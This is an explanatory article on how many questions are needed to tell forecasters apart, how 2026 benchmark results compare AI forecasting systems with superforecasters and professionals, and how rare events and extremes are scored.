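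The tester also has to decide which questions belong in the same group. Questions about an election, a currency and a trade agreement may look unrelated even though one result could affect all three.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

The calculations so far rely on both forecasters answering the same questions. Otherwise, the worse forecaster can look better because their events were easier to predict.

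Telling two forecasters apart takes far more questions if they answer separate ones, even if both sets are equally hard. Suppose every event has an 80% chance, and one forecaster always says 80% while the other always says 90%. They need 502 shared questions, or about 12,500 each if the questions are separate. Sharing questions reduces the number needed because the same outcome counts for or against both forecasters, so most of the luck cancels.

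Difficulty adjustment tries to make forecasters' scores comparable by measuring each score against others' scores on the same question. Suppose Ana's average penalty is 0.09 on questions where the crowd's is 0.10, and Ben's is 0.16 on questions where the crowd's is 0.20. Ana has the better raw score, but Ben beat the crowd by more.

A crowd forecast can also remove much of the luck. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 90%, if the crowd says 85% on every question, subtracting its penalty from each forecaster's reduces the requirement from 12,500 separate questions each to about 250. If the crowd says 70%, the requirement is about 2,500 each, because the crowd's forecast is further from both forecasters' and cancels less of the luck. The adjustment also assumes that the crowd is equally accurate on both sets of questions. A forecaster who answers only questions on which the crowd is poorly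 informed will look more skilled than one who is compared with a well-informed crowd.

A more elaborate method, item response theory (IRT), comes from exam design. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more. *An IRT forecasting model*, by Bo, Budescu and colleagues, adapts it to geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting tournaments. The model also estimates how sharply each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Its ratings correlated highly with the forecasters' Brier scores, so the adjustment probably changed few people's standing by much. It should matter more where people choose very different questions.

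Timing creates a similar problem, because a question usually gets easier as its settlement date approaches. Someone who waits until the last week can get a better Brier score than a more skilled forecaster who answered months earlier. Some researchers therefore score each person's current forecast every day and average the daily scores.

### Many forecasters at once

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across hundreds of forecasters. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly tests AI systems and people on new questions. It had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it in a one-sided 5% test.

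The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 527 tests, each forecaster must pass at about the 0.0095% level instead of 5%. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the forecasters resemble each other. The stricter threshold multiplies the number of questions needed by about 3.4, so detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 1,180 questions instead of 348.

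Dominus found that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled market questions scored worse than the market price they had been given. Two appeared to beat the price when tested individually, but neither did after correction for multiple tests. Failing such a strict test is weak evidence that a forecaster has no edge.

Less strict corrections limit the share of false discoveries among the forecasters declared better, rather than the chance of making any false discovery. They suit a tester who wants a list of promising candidates and can tolerate a few mistakes.

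The leader's score also tends to exaggerate the leader's skill. Suppose 100 AI systems are all exactly as good as the market, and each one's measured edge over the market on 350 questions has a standard error of 0.008. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will show an edge of about 0.02 on average, purely by luck. A tester can avoid this by choosing the leader on one set of questions and measuring its edge on another.

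### Checking the leaderboard repeatedly

Checking the same comparison repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so someone could check after each update and stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. If two forecasters are equally good, ten equally spaced checks have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is about 37% with 100 checks, and it approaches 100% if the checks never end.

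One remedy is to fix the number of questions in advance and test only once. Another is an anytime-valid method, whose false-alarm rate stays the same however often the tester looks. In a simple version, which works like a bet, the tester starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 1 plus the score difference after each question. In the comparison of 50% and 60% on even-odds questions, the tester multiplies by 1.11 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.91 if it does.

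If the forecaster under test has no advantage on any question, the expected sum never grows. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a sum, starting at $1, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the sum after every question and declare that forecaster better as soon as it reaches $20.

In this example, the bet takes about 600 questions on average to reach $20. A one-sided test with a fixed length and 80% power needs about 620. The comparison slightly favors the bet because its size happens to suit even-odds questions. In roughly 15% of records, the bet would take more than 1,000 questions to reach $20.

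*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, by Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas, presents an anytime-valid method for comparing two forecasters. After each question settles, the method updates a range for the true average difference in their scores so far. The chance that the range ever misses the true average is at most 5%. Questions may differ in difficulty, and outcomes may depend on earlier ones, but the basic method assumes that each question settles before the next forecast.

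### Whole distributions instead of yes or no

A tester can learn more from each outcome by asking forecasters to predict a quantity instead of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve, and a biased forecaster's curve is centered a quarter of a standard deviation too high. If the question is whether the temperature will exceed the true median, the biased forecaster says 60% instead of 50%, and telling that forecaster from an accurate one takes about 800 questions. Scoring both forecasters' full curves with the log score takes about 500.

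Scoring full probability curves also reveals errors that a yes-or-no question can miss. If a forecaster's curve has the right center but is 20% too narrow, the forecaster will still correctly give a 50% chance that the outcome exceeds the median. The log score on the full curve detects this error after about 370 questions. Ten yes-or-no questions about the same temperature are a poor substitute for ten separate outcomes, since one measurement settles them all.

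Forecasts of many quantities at once are harder to test. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, built artificial cases with a known true distribution and gave the forecast one of 19 kinds of error. They measured how reliably five common proper scoring rules distinguished the faulty forecast from the truth at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rules generally failed to detect some basic errors. A proper rule gives the true distribution the best score on average, but it can still miss a serious mistake in a record of realistic length.

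Missing how outcomes are related can be expensive. In an example from Marcotte and colleagues, the manager of several solar plants must decide a day ahead which ones to run and how much electricity to promise. If the forecast is accurate for each plant but misses that neighboring plants have the same weather, the manager may run plants in only one area, where a single storm could cut most of the output. In theory, the log score is the best at detecting such errors, but it requires probabilities that are hard to calculate with many forecasting models.

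### Finding skilled forecasters early

Organizers often want to pick out skilled forecasters without proving that each one is better than a particular rival. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe a standard approach, in which organizers with enough resources recruit thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and choose the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project used the same cutoff to select its superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) warns that identifying these forecasters can take thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years, and that fewer questions make the selection less reliable.

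One hundred settled questions can be enough to tell two forecasters apart, because differences in skill are often large and an occasional mistake is acceptable. Suppose one person's forecasts miss the true probability by 10 percentage points and another's by 25, in random directions, on questions with a true probability of 50%. After 100 questions, the better forecaster has the better score about 97% of the time, although the lead is statistically significant by the usual test only about half the time.

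Some of the top 2% of forecasters will still be there by luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a group that scored 0.06 better than average should score only about 0.03 better on new questions.

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* proposes scoring forecasts without waiting for questions to settle, by replacing the unknown outcome with a suitable proxy, such as the crowd's average forecast. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* adds that comparing a forecaster's predictions with those of other forecasters can avoid the measurement error that uncertain outcomes introduce.

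Scoring forecasters against a crowd's forecast instead of the outcomes can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. On an even-odds question, the outcome is always 50 points from the true probability. If the crowd's forecast is only ten points off, in a random direction each time, detecting a ten-point error takes about 31 questions instead of 784. A tester who already has the outcomes can use a similar method, scoring everyone against an average of the most accurate forecasters.

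Another method asks people to predict what others will forecast, since those who do this well can also forecast fairly accurately. A newsletter article, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that methods based on other people's forecasts are almost as effective as scoring against outcomes. The research paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposes a scoring method for identifying skilled forecasters sooner.

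Scoring forecasters by their distance from a crowd's forecast is only as reliable as that forecast. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, the crowd always says 56%, and two forecasters always say 50% and 60%. The forecaster who says 60% is less accurate but closer to the crowd, and so wins every comparison, however many questions there are. This method is least suited to finding people who know something the crowd does not, because it penalizes them for disagreeing until the outcomes show they were right.

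## How AI forecasters compare with people on settled questions

Two live tests, ForecastBench from the Forecasting Research Institute and FutureEval from Metaculus, compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters on questions whose outcomes are unknown at the time of forecasting. People were clearly ahead on both at first. By the second half of 2026, neither test showed a detectable difference between the best AI systems and its human experts, though this does not show that they are equally good.

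### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe a test that asks only about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Every two weeks the institute issues a new set of yes-or-no questions, currently 500, half of each kind:

- Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December 2025. Forecasters answer for up to eight settlement dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
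- Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

Entrants answer questions from different rounds, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so it estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally.

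A new system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because earlier rankings are too unstable. Dominus, summarizing the institute's own analysis, reports that even then only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters beat the best model by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 0.1% of the time. The models did about as well as the public's median answer.

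The gap then narrowed quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the best systems, from Elon Musk's xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI, 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

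The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's newest system had a p-value of 0.41 when compared with the superforecasters, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

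### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

FutureEval has people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Metaculus ran from January to April, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

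Metaculus then compares a team of bots with a team of professionals. Each team usually forecasts the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck in the selection does not inflate its score.

The head-to-head score uses the log score, multiplied by 100, and is negative when the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, if the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1 means they gave it a little over 69%.

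The table combines the scores and 95% ranges from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the summer result from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column applies the usual 80% power standard to each season's noise.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% range | Smallest gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
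| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

The summer range is a calculation from the average and its p-value of 0.935, which together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points.

The bots gained almost 19 points from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, four times the standard error of the change, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Still, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot in spring. In summer four professionals did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

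These results describe specialized forecasting systems more than ordinary chatbots. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of web research at once, passes the results to AI models and combines several forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give a model some news and a fixed prompt. Spring was the first time none of them reached the top ten. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Including poor bots can also lower a team's score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

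### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equal, and the test could have missed a real difference between them.

A three-point advantage for the professionals would be roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 68%. If they really had that advantage, the test would detect it about 16% of the time with the noise seen in summer and less than 40% of the time with the noise seen in spring. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points at the spring noise level would take about 1,650 questions, but the professionals answered 99.

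To show that two forecasters are about equal, a tester first decides how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the whole range of plausible gaps, usually a 90% range, is smaller than that. With a limit of five points, the spring result would pass, since its range is −4.3 to 1.8. The summer result would fail, with a range of −5.6 to 5.0, although its average is much closer to zero. The summer result's high p-value is partly due to a noisier season.

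The average score across the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the less noisy one, is about −1.0, with a 95% range of −4.1 to 2.1. The professionals could plausibly lead by two or three points, but no longer by ten, which would have been normal in 2024.

ForecastBench's market comparison is even weaker. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' penalty was 0.0173 lower than the market price's, and that the penalty for Cassi's system was 0.0220 lower. Given the margins of error, Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.020 worse than the superforecasters to 0.029 better. For comparison, the institute relied on an overall gap of 0.020 in October 2025 when it said that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

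More AI forecasts would not remove the uncertainty in this comparison, because much of it comes from the superforecasters' scores. Only 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the comparison would usually miss any gap below about 0.024. The dataset questions have 521 settled outcomes, but these come from at most 110 different questions, each with several settlement dates. Outcomes for the same question are related, so they provide less information than 521 independent outcomes would.

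In July the institute noted that the ranges overlapped heavily and were more consistent with equal performance than with an AI lead. Metaculus also warned readers not to treat its spring result as a tie. Others have repeated the claim in stronger terms. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places on that contest's summer leaderboard on 20 August. Those placings are evidence that bots can compete with strong human forecasters, although luck strongly affects who finishes at the top of large contests.

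### The human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with people who stopped competing two years ago. In *Not So Fast*, it also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams did better than individuals in earlier research. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that they had to answer many questions in little time. About eight people answered each question, while the company's clients typically get forecasts from at least 16. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the facts about the 2024 round are not in dispute.

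The age of the baseline matters because the superforecasters and the latest systems have not forecast any of the same questions. On dataset questions, the institute has to compare them through models that share questions with each. Suppose an older model was 0.05 worse than the superforecasters in 2024 and is 0.05 worse than a new system on questions from 2026. The new system then looks as good as the superforecasters. But the older model's training data are more out of date by 2026. If that makes its forecasts 0.02 worse, the comparison overstates the new system's performance by 0.02.

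The institute limits this problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once its training data are more than a year old. Comparisons across two years then need a chain of several models, and each link adds error. The institute defends the method with simulations in which the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. It accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

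Market questions need no chain, since everyone's score is relative to the market price. But the comparison is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat in both periods. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and the people's questions had a different mix of prices from the AI systems' questions. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, so the mix probably doesn't explain the result.

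Published scores can also mislead when compared across dates. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as one minus the square root of the Brier score, as a percentage. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index adds back the average difficulty of all the settled questions, and those had become harder.

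A system's early results can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below them. When the institute announced parity in July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard.

FutureEval best answers the objection about the frozen baseline, because people there make new forecasts on the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment's July article cited FutureEval because the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". With the spring and summer results now out, FutureEval no longer supports the article's case. The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

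### How much comes from the market price

AI systems on the main ForecastBench leaderboard receive the market price for each market question, dated ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the price itself. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that receive neither prices nor tools.

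Using market prices is legitimate. The superforecasters saw them too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's January system had a language model reconsider its forecast if it was far from the market price, which improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01. But a forecaster can score well by copying the price without knowing anything about the subject, so forecasters should be judged on how much they add to it.

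Dominus's finding that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price rests on 423,396 forecasts and at least 50 settled market questions per entrant. But ForecastBench measures difficulty with the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price entrants saw and harder to beat. On questions where both are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant who copied the older price would therefore trail the newer one by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have done at least as well as the price they saw.

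Dominus therefore also calculated that an entrant who copied the older price would get an index of 70.9. About three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The superforecasters beat 70.9 by 4.7 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.7.

Before correction for multiple tests, only Cassi and the superforecasters beat even the newer market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to report these p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. Dominus counts about 90 entrants that could plausibly be as good as the market. If any of them could have topped the leaderboard, Cassi's corrected p-value is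 about 0.36.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it, since two good forecasters will often agree and outside teams don't publish what their systems looked at. The clearest evidence comes from the institute's own simple entries, which it runs both with and without the price. Across 30 runs, their typical index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. These models would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

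*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the little-known group Vaticinus Research, similarly estimates from 25 ForecastBench rounds that leading models add almost nothing to the market price and that newer models add no more than older ones. It estimates that superforecasters added far more in their single round. The paper appeared in June, before Cassi's newest system reached the main leaderboard, and its data on human forecasters are the same small set from 2024.

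The best AI systems have nevertheless improved relative to market prices. In April 2026 the best system's index on market questions was 75.8, half a point below the score of the newer market price. In August, Cassi's system scored more than four points above the newer market price. Luck may account for part of that lead, and measuring how much will require new questions.

### Why tests on past events flatter AI

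Several claims that AI had matched top forecasters predate these live results, and most relied on backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. Besides the search-engine leaks that Paleka and colleagues found, models may know the outcome from training, and telling them to ignore it does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend not to know an outcome differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know it.

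The same review describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Critics found several problems:

- The lead depended on a statistical correction of the system's forecasts, without which it scored 0.0999. The crowd's forecasts received no such correction.
- Google had assigned wrong dates to some pages, so articles written after the event could pass a filter meant to exclude them.
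- There was confusion over when the model's training data ended.
- An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

AIA Forecaster combines the forecasts of several AI agents that search the web. Its developers reported a Brier score of 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. They also checked the search results for information from after the forecast date and found it in 1.65% of them.

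Even a small share of results with leaks can affect many questions, because a system reads many results for each one. If it reads 20, and leaks are spread at random, about 28% of questions have at least one. Most leaks may be harmless. But a leak that moves a forecast halfway to the truth cuts its penalty by three quarters, or about 0.08 on a typical question here. Leaks of that size on 4% of the questions would be enough to produce the system's whole lead of 0.003.

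The developers also tested AIA Forecaster live on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025. It scored 0.1002, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. No superforecasters took part.

Backtests are still useful for building forecasting systems, because a developer can compare two versions in a day instead of waiting months. Leaked information about outcomes does little harm to that comparison if it helps both versions equally. It does much more harm when a system is compared with people who forecast before the event, because only the system could have benefited from the leak. Metaculus notes that some systems developed with strict backtests later did well in live tournaments, including one from the company Mantic, though others did just as well without them.

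## Rare events that belong to a known class

Large earthquakes, reactor accidents and severe floods are unlikely in any one place and year, but each has happened many times somewhere. The past cases form a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the present one to supply its base rate. Forecasts of such events can therefore build up a track record, unlike forecasts of events with no precedent, but in most of that record the forecast event does not occur.

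### Thirty-one events

Telling an accurate forecaster from a biased one takes n = 7.84 × 4q(1 − q)/d² questions, where q is the true probability and d is the biased forecaster's error. If q is small and the biased forecaster says twice the true probability, d equals q and n is about 31/q. The event happens in a share q of those questions, so the tester needs about 31 events, however small q is.

Counting events gives the same result. If 31 events are expected, chance typically moves the count by √31, or 5.6. The forecaster who doubled the probability expects about 63. The two forecasters have equal Brier scores if the count is 47, midway between their expectations. That is 2.8 standard deviations above 31, the distance that the usual test needs for 80% power.

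A forecast half as large as the truth is harder to detect, requiring about 125 events. The biased forecaster would expect 63. A count of 125 has a standard deviation of about 11, so the midpoint of 94 is again 2.8 standard deviations below it.

| True probability | Trials to expose a forecast twice as large | Trials to expose a forecast half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282 | 1,129 |
| 1% | 3,105 | 12,419 |
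| 0.1% | 31,329 | 125,315 |
| 0.01% | 313,569 | 1,254,275 |

Under the log score the two requirements are closer together, at about 40 events and 101 events.

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening at a given site in a given year. Distinguishing that chance from 2% would take 3,100 years of records at a single river gauge, or 31 years at 100 gauges. Pooling the gauges works only if the rivers flood independently, and rivers fed by the same storms do not.

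### A record with no events

Even a record with no events gives an upper bound on the probability of the event. If the probability is p, the chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper confidence bound at 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 trials without an event and 0.1% after 3,000.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. If 1,500 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 500. Regulators also want companies to use the rule for side effects that doctors report only after the drug goes on sale, but applying it to these can make them look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews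 of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, since n should include only patients in whom someone would have noticed the problem.

A record with no events helps little in comparing forecasters. The chance of seeing no events in 3,000 trials is 5% if the true probability per trial is 0.1%, 74% if it is 0.01%, and 97% if it is 0.001%. This result is therefore evidence against 0.1% but barely distinguishes 0.01% from 0.001%. Under any proper score, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability also does best on such a record, even if that probability was 0%.

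### A forecast of 0%

The Brier and log scores differ sharply for that person once events start to happen. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says p when the true probability is q has an expected loss (p − q)² higher than one who says q. For a flat 0%, the difference is q², so it scores better on average than any forecast above 2q. The table gives the expected losses when the true probability is 0.1%.

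| Forecast | Expected Brier loss, in millionths | Expected log loss, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.25% | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.4% | 9.00 | 1.62 |

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) uses the forecasts of 0% and 0.25% to argue that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score. Jewson considers 0.25% a reasonable attempt at a very small probability, and 0% a failure because it rules out something that happens. The log score also ranks 0.25% above 0%, since it depends on the ratio between forecast and truth rather than the difference.

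The Brier and log scores rank the two forecasts differently because they give different weights to the people who might use them. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% misleads people who should act on even smaller risks, such as the operator of a dam above a city. A forecast of 0.25% misleads people whose threshold for acting lies between 0.1% and 0.25%, who will pay for protection they don't need. The second range is wider, so the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, ranks 0% higher. The log score gives the lowest thresholds far more weight, so it ranks 0.25% higher.

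The log score gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty only once the event happens. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials pass without an event, and until one occurs, a forecaster who says 0% ranks first under both scores.

### Simulated earthquakes

Serafini and colleagues measured how often a tester could pick a winner between two models in such conditions. They set the true probability of an earthquake at 0.1% per area, close to what seismologists had estimated for the neighborhood of L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. One model gave that probability and the other gave a third of it. The tester picked a winner only if the 95% range for the expected score difference excluded zero.

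With 10,000 areas, the correct model expects ten earthquakes and the rival expects 3.3. The correct model wins under the Brier score only if at least 13 earthquakes happen, and under the log score only if at least 12 do. The table gives the same calculation for the other sample sizes studied.

| Areas | Earthquakes expected | Correct model wins, Brier score | Correct model wins, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
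| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 36% | 53% |

In nearly all the other cases, the test is inconclusive. With 10,000 areas, it favors the wrong model only 0.05% of the time under either score. The greater danger is that a model three times too low will stay in use for decades because nobody can show that it is wrong. By the sample-size formula, 80% power under the Brier score would take about 71,000 areas.

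Forecasts of real earthquakes are even harder to judge because earthquakes cluster, so neighboring areas and successive weeks are not independent trials. Serafini and colleagues suggest a test that allows for this correlation. They also found that the usual bell-curve margin of error is unreliable for Brier scores at such low probabilities, because a handful of events cause almost all of the variation.

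### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Although the events carry most of the information, forecasts can't be judged by them alone. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over their failure to warn the public. In 2015 Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's two-year sentence. A probability of 0.1% before an earthquake may have been exactly right, and one earthquake is not enough to show that it was wrong.

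Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that scoring forecasts only when a disaster happens rewards people who always predict one. If a tester scores only the years with a flood, someone who forecasts a flood with certainty every year gets a perfect score. Giving disasters extra weight has a similar effect. If they count ten times as much as quiet years, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by saying about 9%, under any proper scoring rule. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters can gain great credit from an alarm that comes true and lose nothing from a false one that nobody checks.

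To measure the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose center varied from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew the center, and the "unconditional" one knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knew the center but always added 2.5 long-run standard deviations to it. Lower penalties are better.

| Forecaster | Log penalty, all outcomes | Log penalty, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted penalty, all outcomes |
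|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

When forecasts are scored only on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist beats a forecaster who has the same information and reports it honestly. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and recessions. When outcomes can be predicted closely, the honest forecaster wins even on the extremes.

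### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The last column of the table uses a score that emphasizes extremes without this flaw. Suppose a forecaster gives a full probability distribution for a river's highest level next year. This distribution includes the probability that the river will exceed any given level, such as five or six meters. The tester adds up the Brier penalties for these probabilities across all levels, giving more weight to high levels, or counts only levels above five meters.

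This threshold-weighted score is proper because the tester fixes the weights before the outcome and scores every year. If the river peaks at three meters, the answer to every question about a higher level is no, and a forecaster who predicted seven meters is penalized on most of them. If a forecaster gives only a single yes-or-no probability, the tester only needs to score the years without a flood as well.

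Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best overall looked poor when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. Threshold weighting mostly restored the original order.

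Threshold weighting does not make a short record more informative. In their simulations, threshold-weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting the worse forecast. Statistical theory explains this when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, because no test then has a better chance of detecting the difference than one based on the total log score over all outcomes. If no outcome in the record passes the threshold, the forecast that gave the extreme region the smaller probability gets the better threshold-weighted score, just as a record with no events favors a forecast of 0%.

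### Pooling small probabilities

A tester can collect rare events faster by combining forecasts about different subjects. Sorting questions by forecast is safe, unlike sorting them by outcome, because events given 1% should happen 1% of the time whatever they are. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to a thousand questions about bank failures, coups, storms and company mergers. About ten of the events should happen, though any count from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. If the events really happen 2% of the time, the count will exceed 17 about 70% of the time. If they happen 0.5% of the time, it will fall below 4 only about a quarter of the time.

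Pooling assumes that the forecaster's 1% forecasts are wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount in every subject. If they are too high for coups and too low for bank failures, the errors can cancel, as in any calibration record that mixes subjects. Splitting the record by subject could reveal the errors, but each part would have only a few events.

Prediction markets offer the largest pools of small probabilities, but even there the results depend on how one pools them. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents would have earned by holding them until settlement. A loss means, roughly, that the events happened less often than the prices implied.

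| How the purchases are combined | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% |

The groups matter because one election can have dozens of contracts, one per candidate, and only one can pay out. Returns were lower in groups with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money. Despite the number of trades, the 95% range for the loss per dollar includes zero. Buyers of these cheap contracts lost money on politics and cryptocurrency, whether each dollar or each contract is weighted equally, and made money on sports.

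It may also be wrong to pool forecasts made at different distances from the event. Le found that Kalshi prices were about right on average in the last hour, but that prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50%. With the average correction for that horizon, a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, so the study does not test forecasts of 1%.

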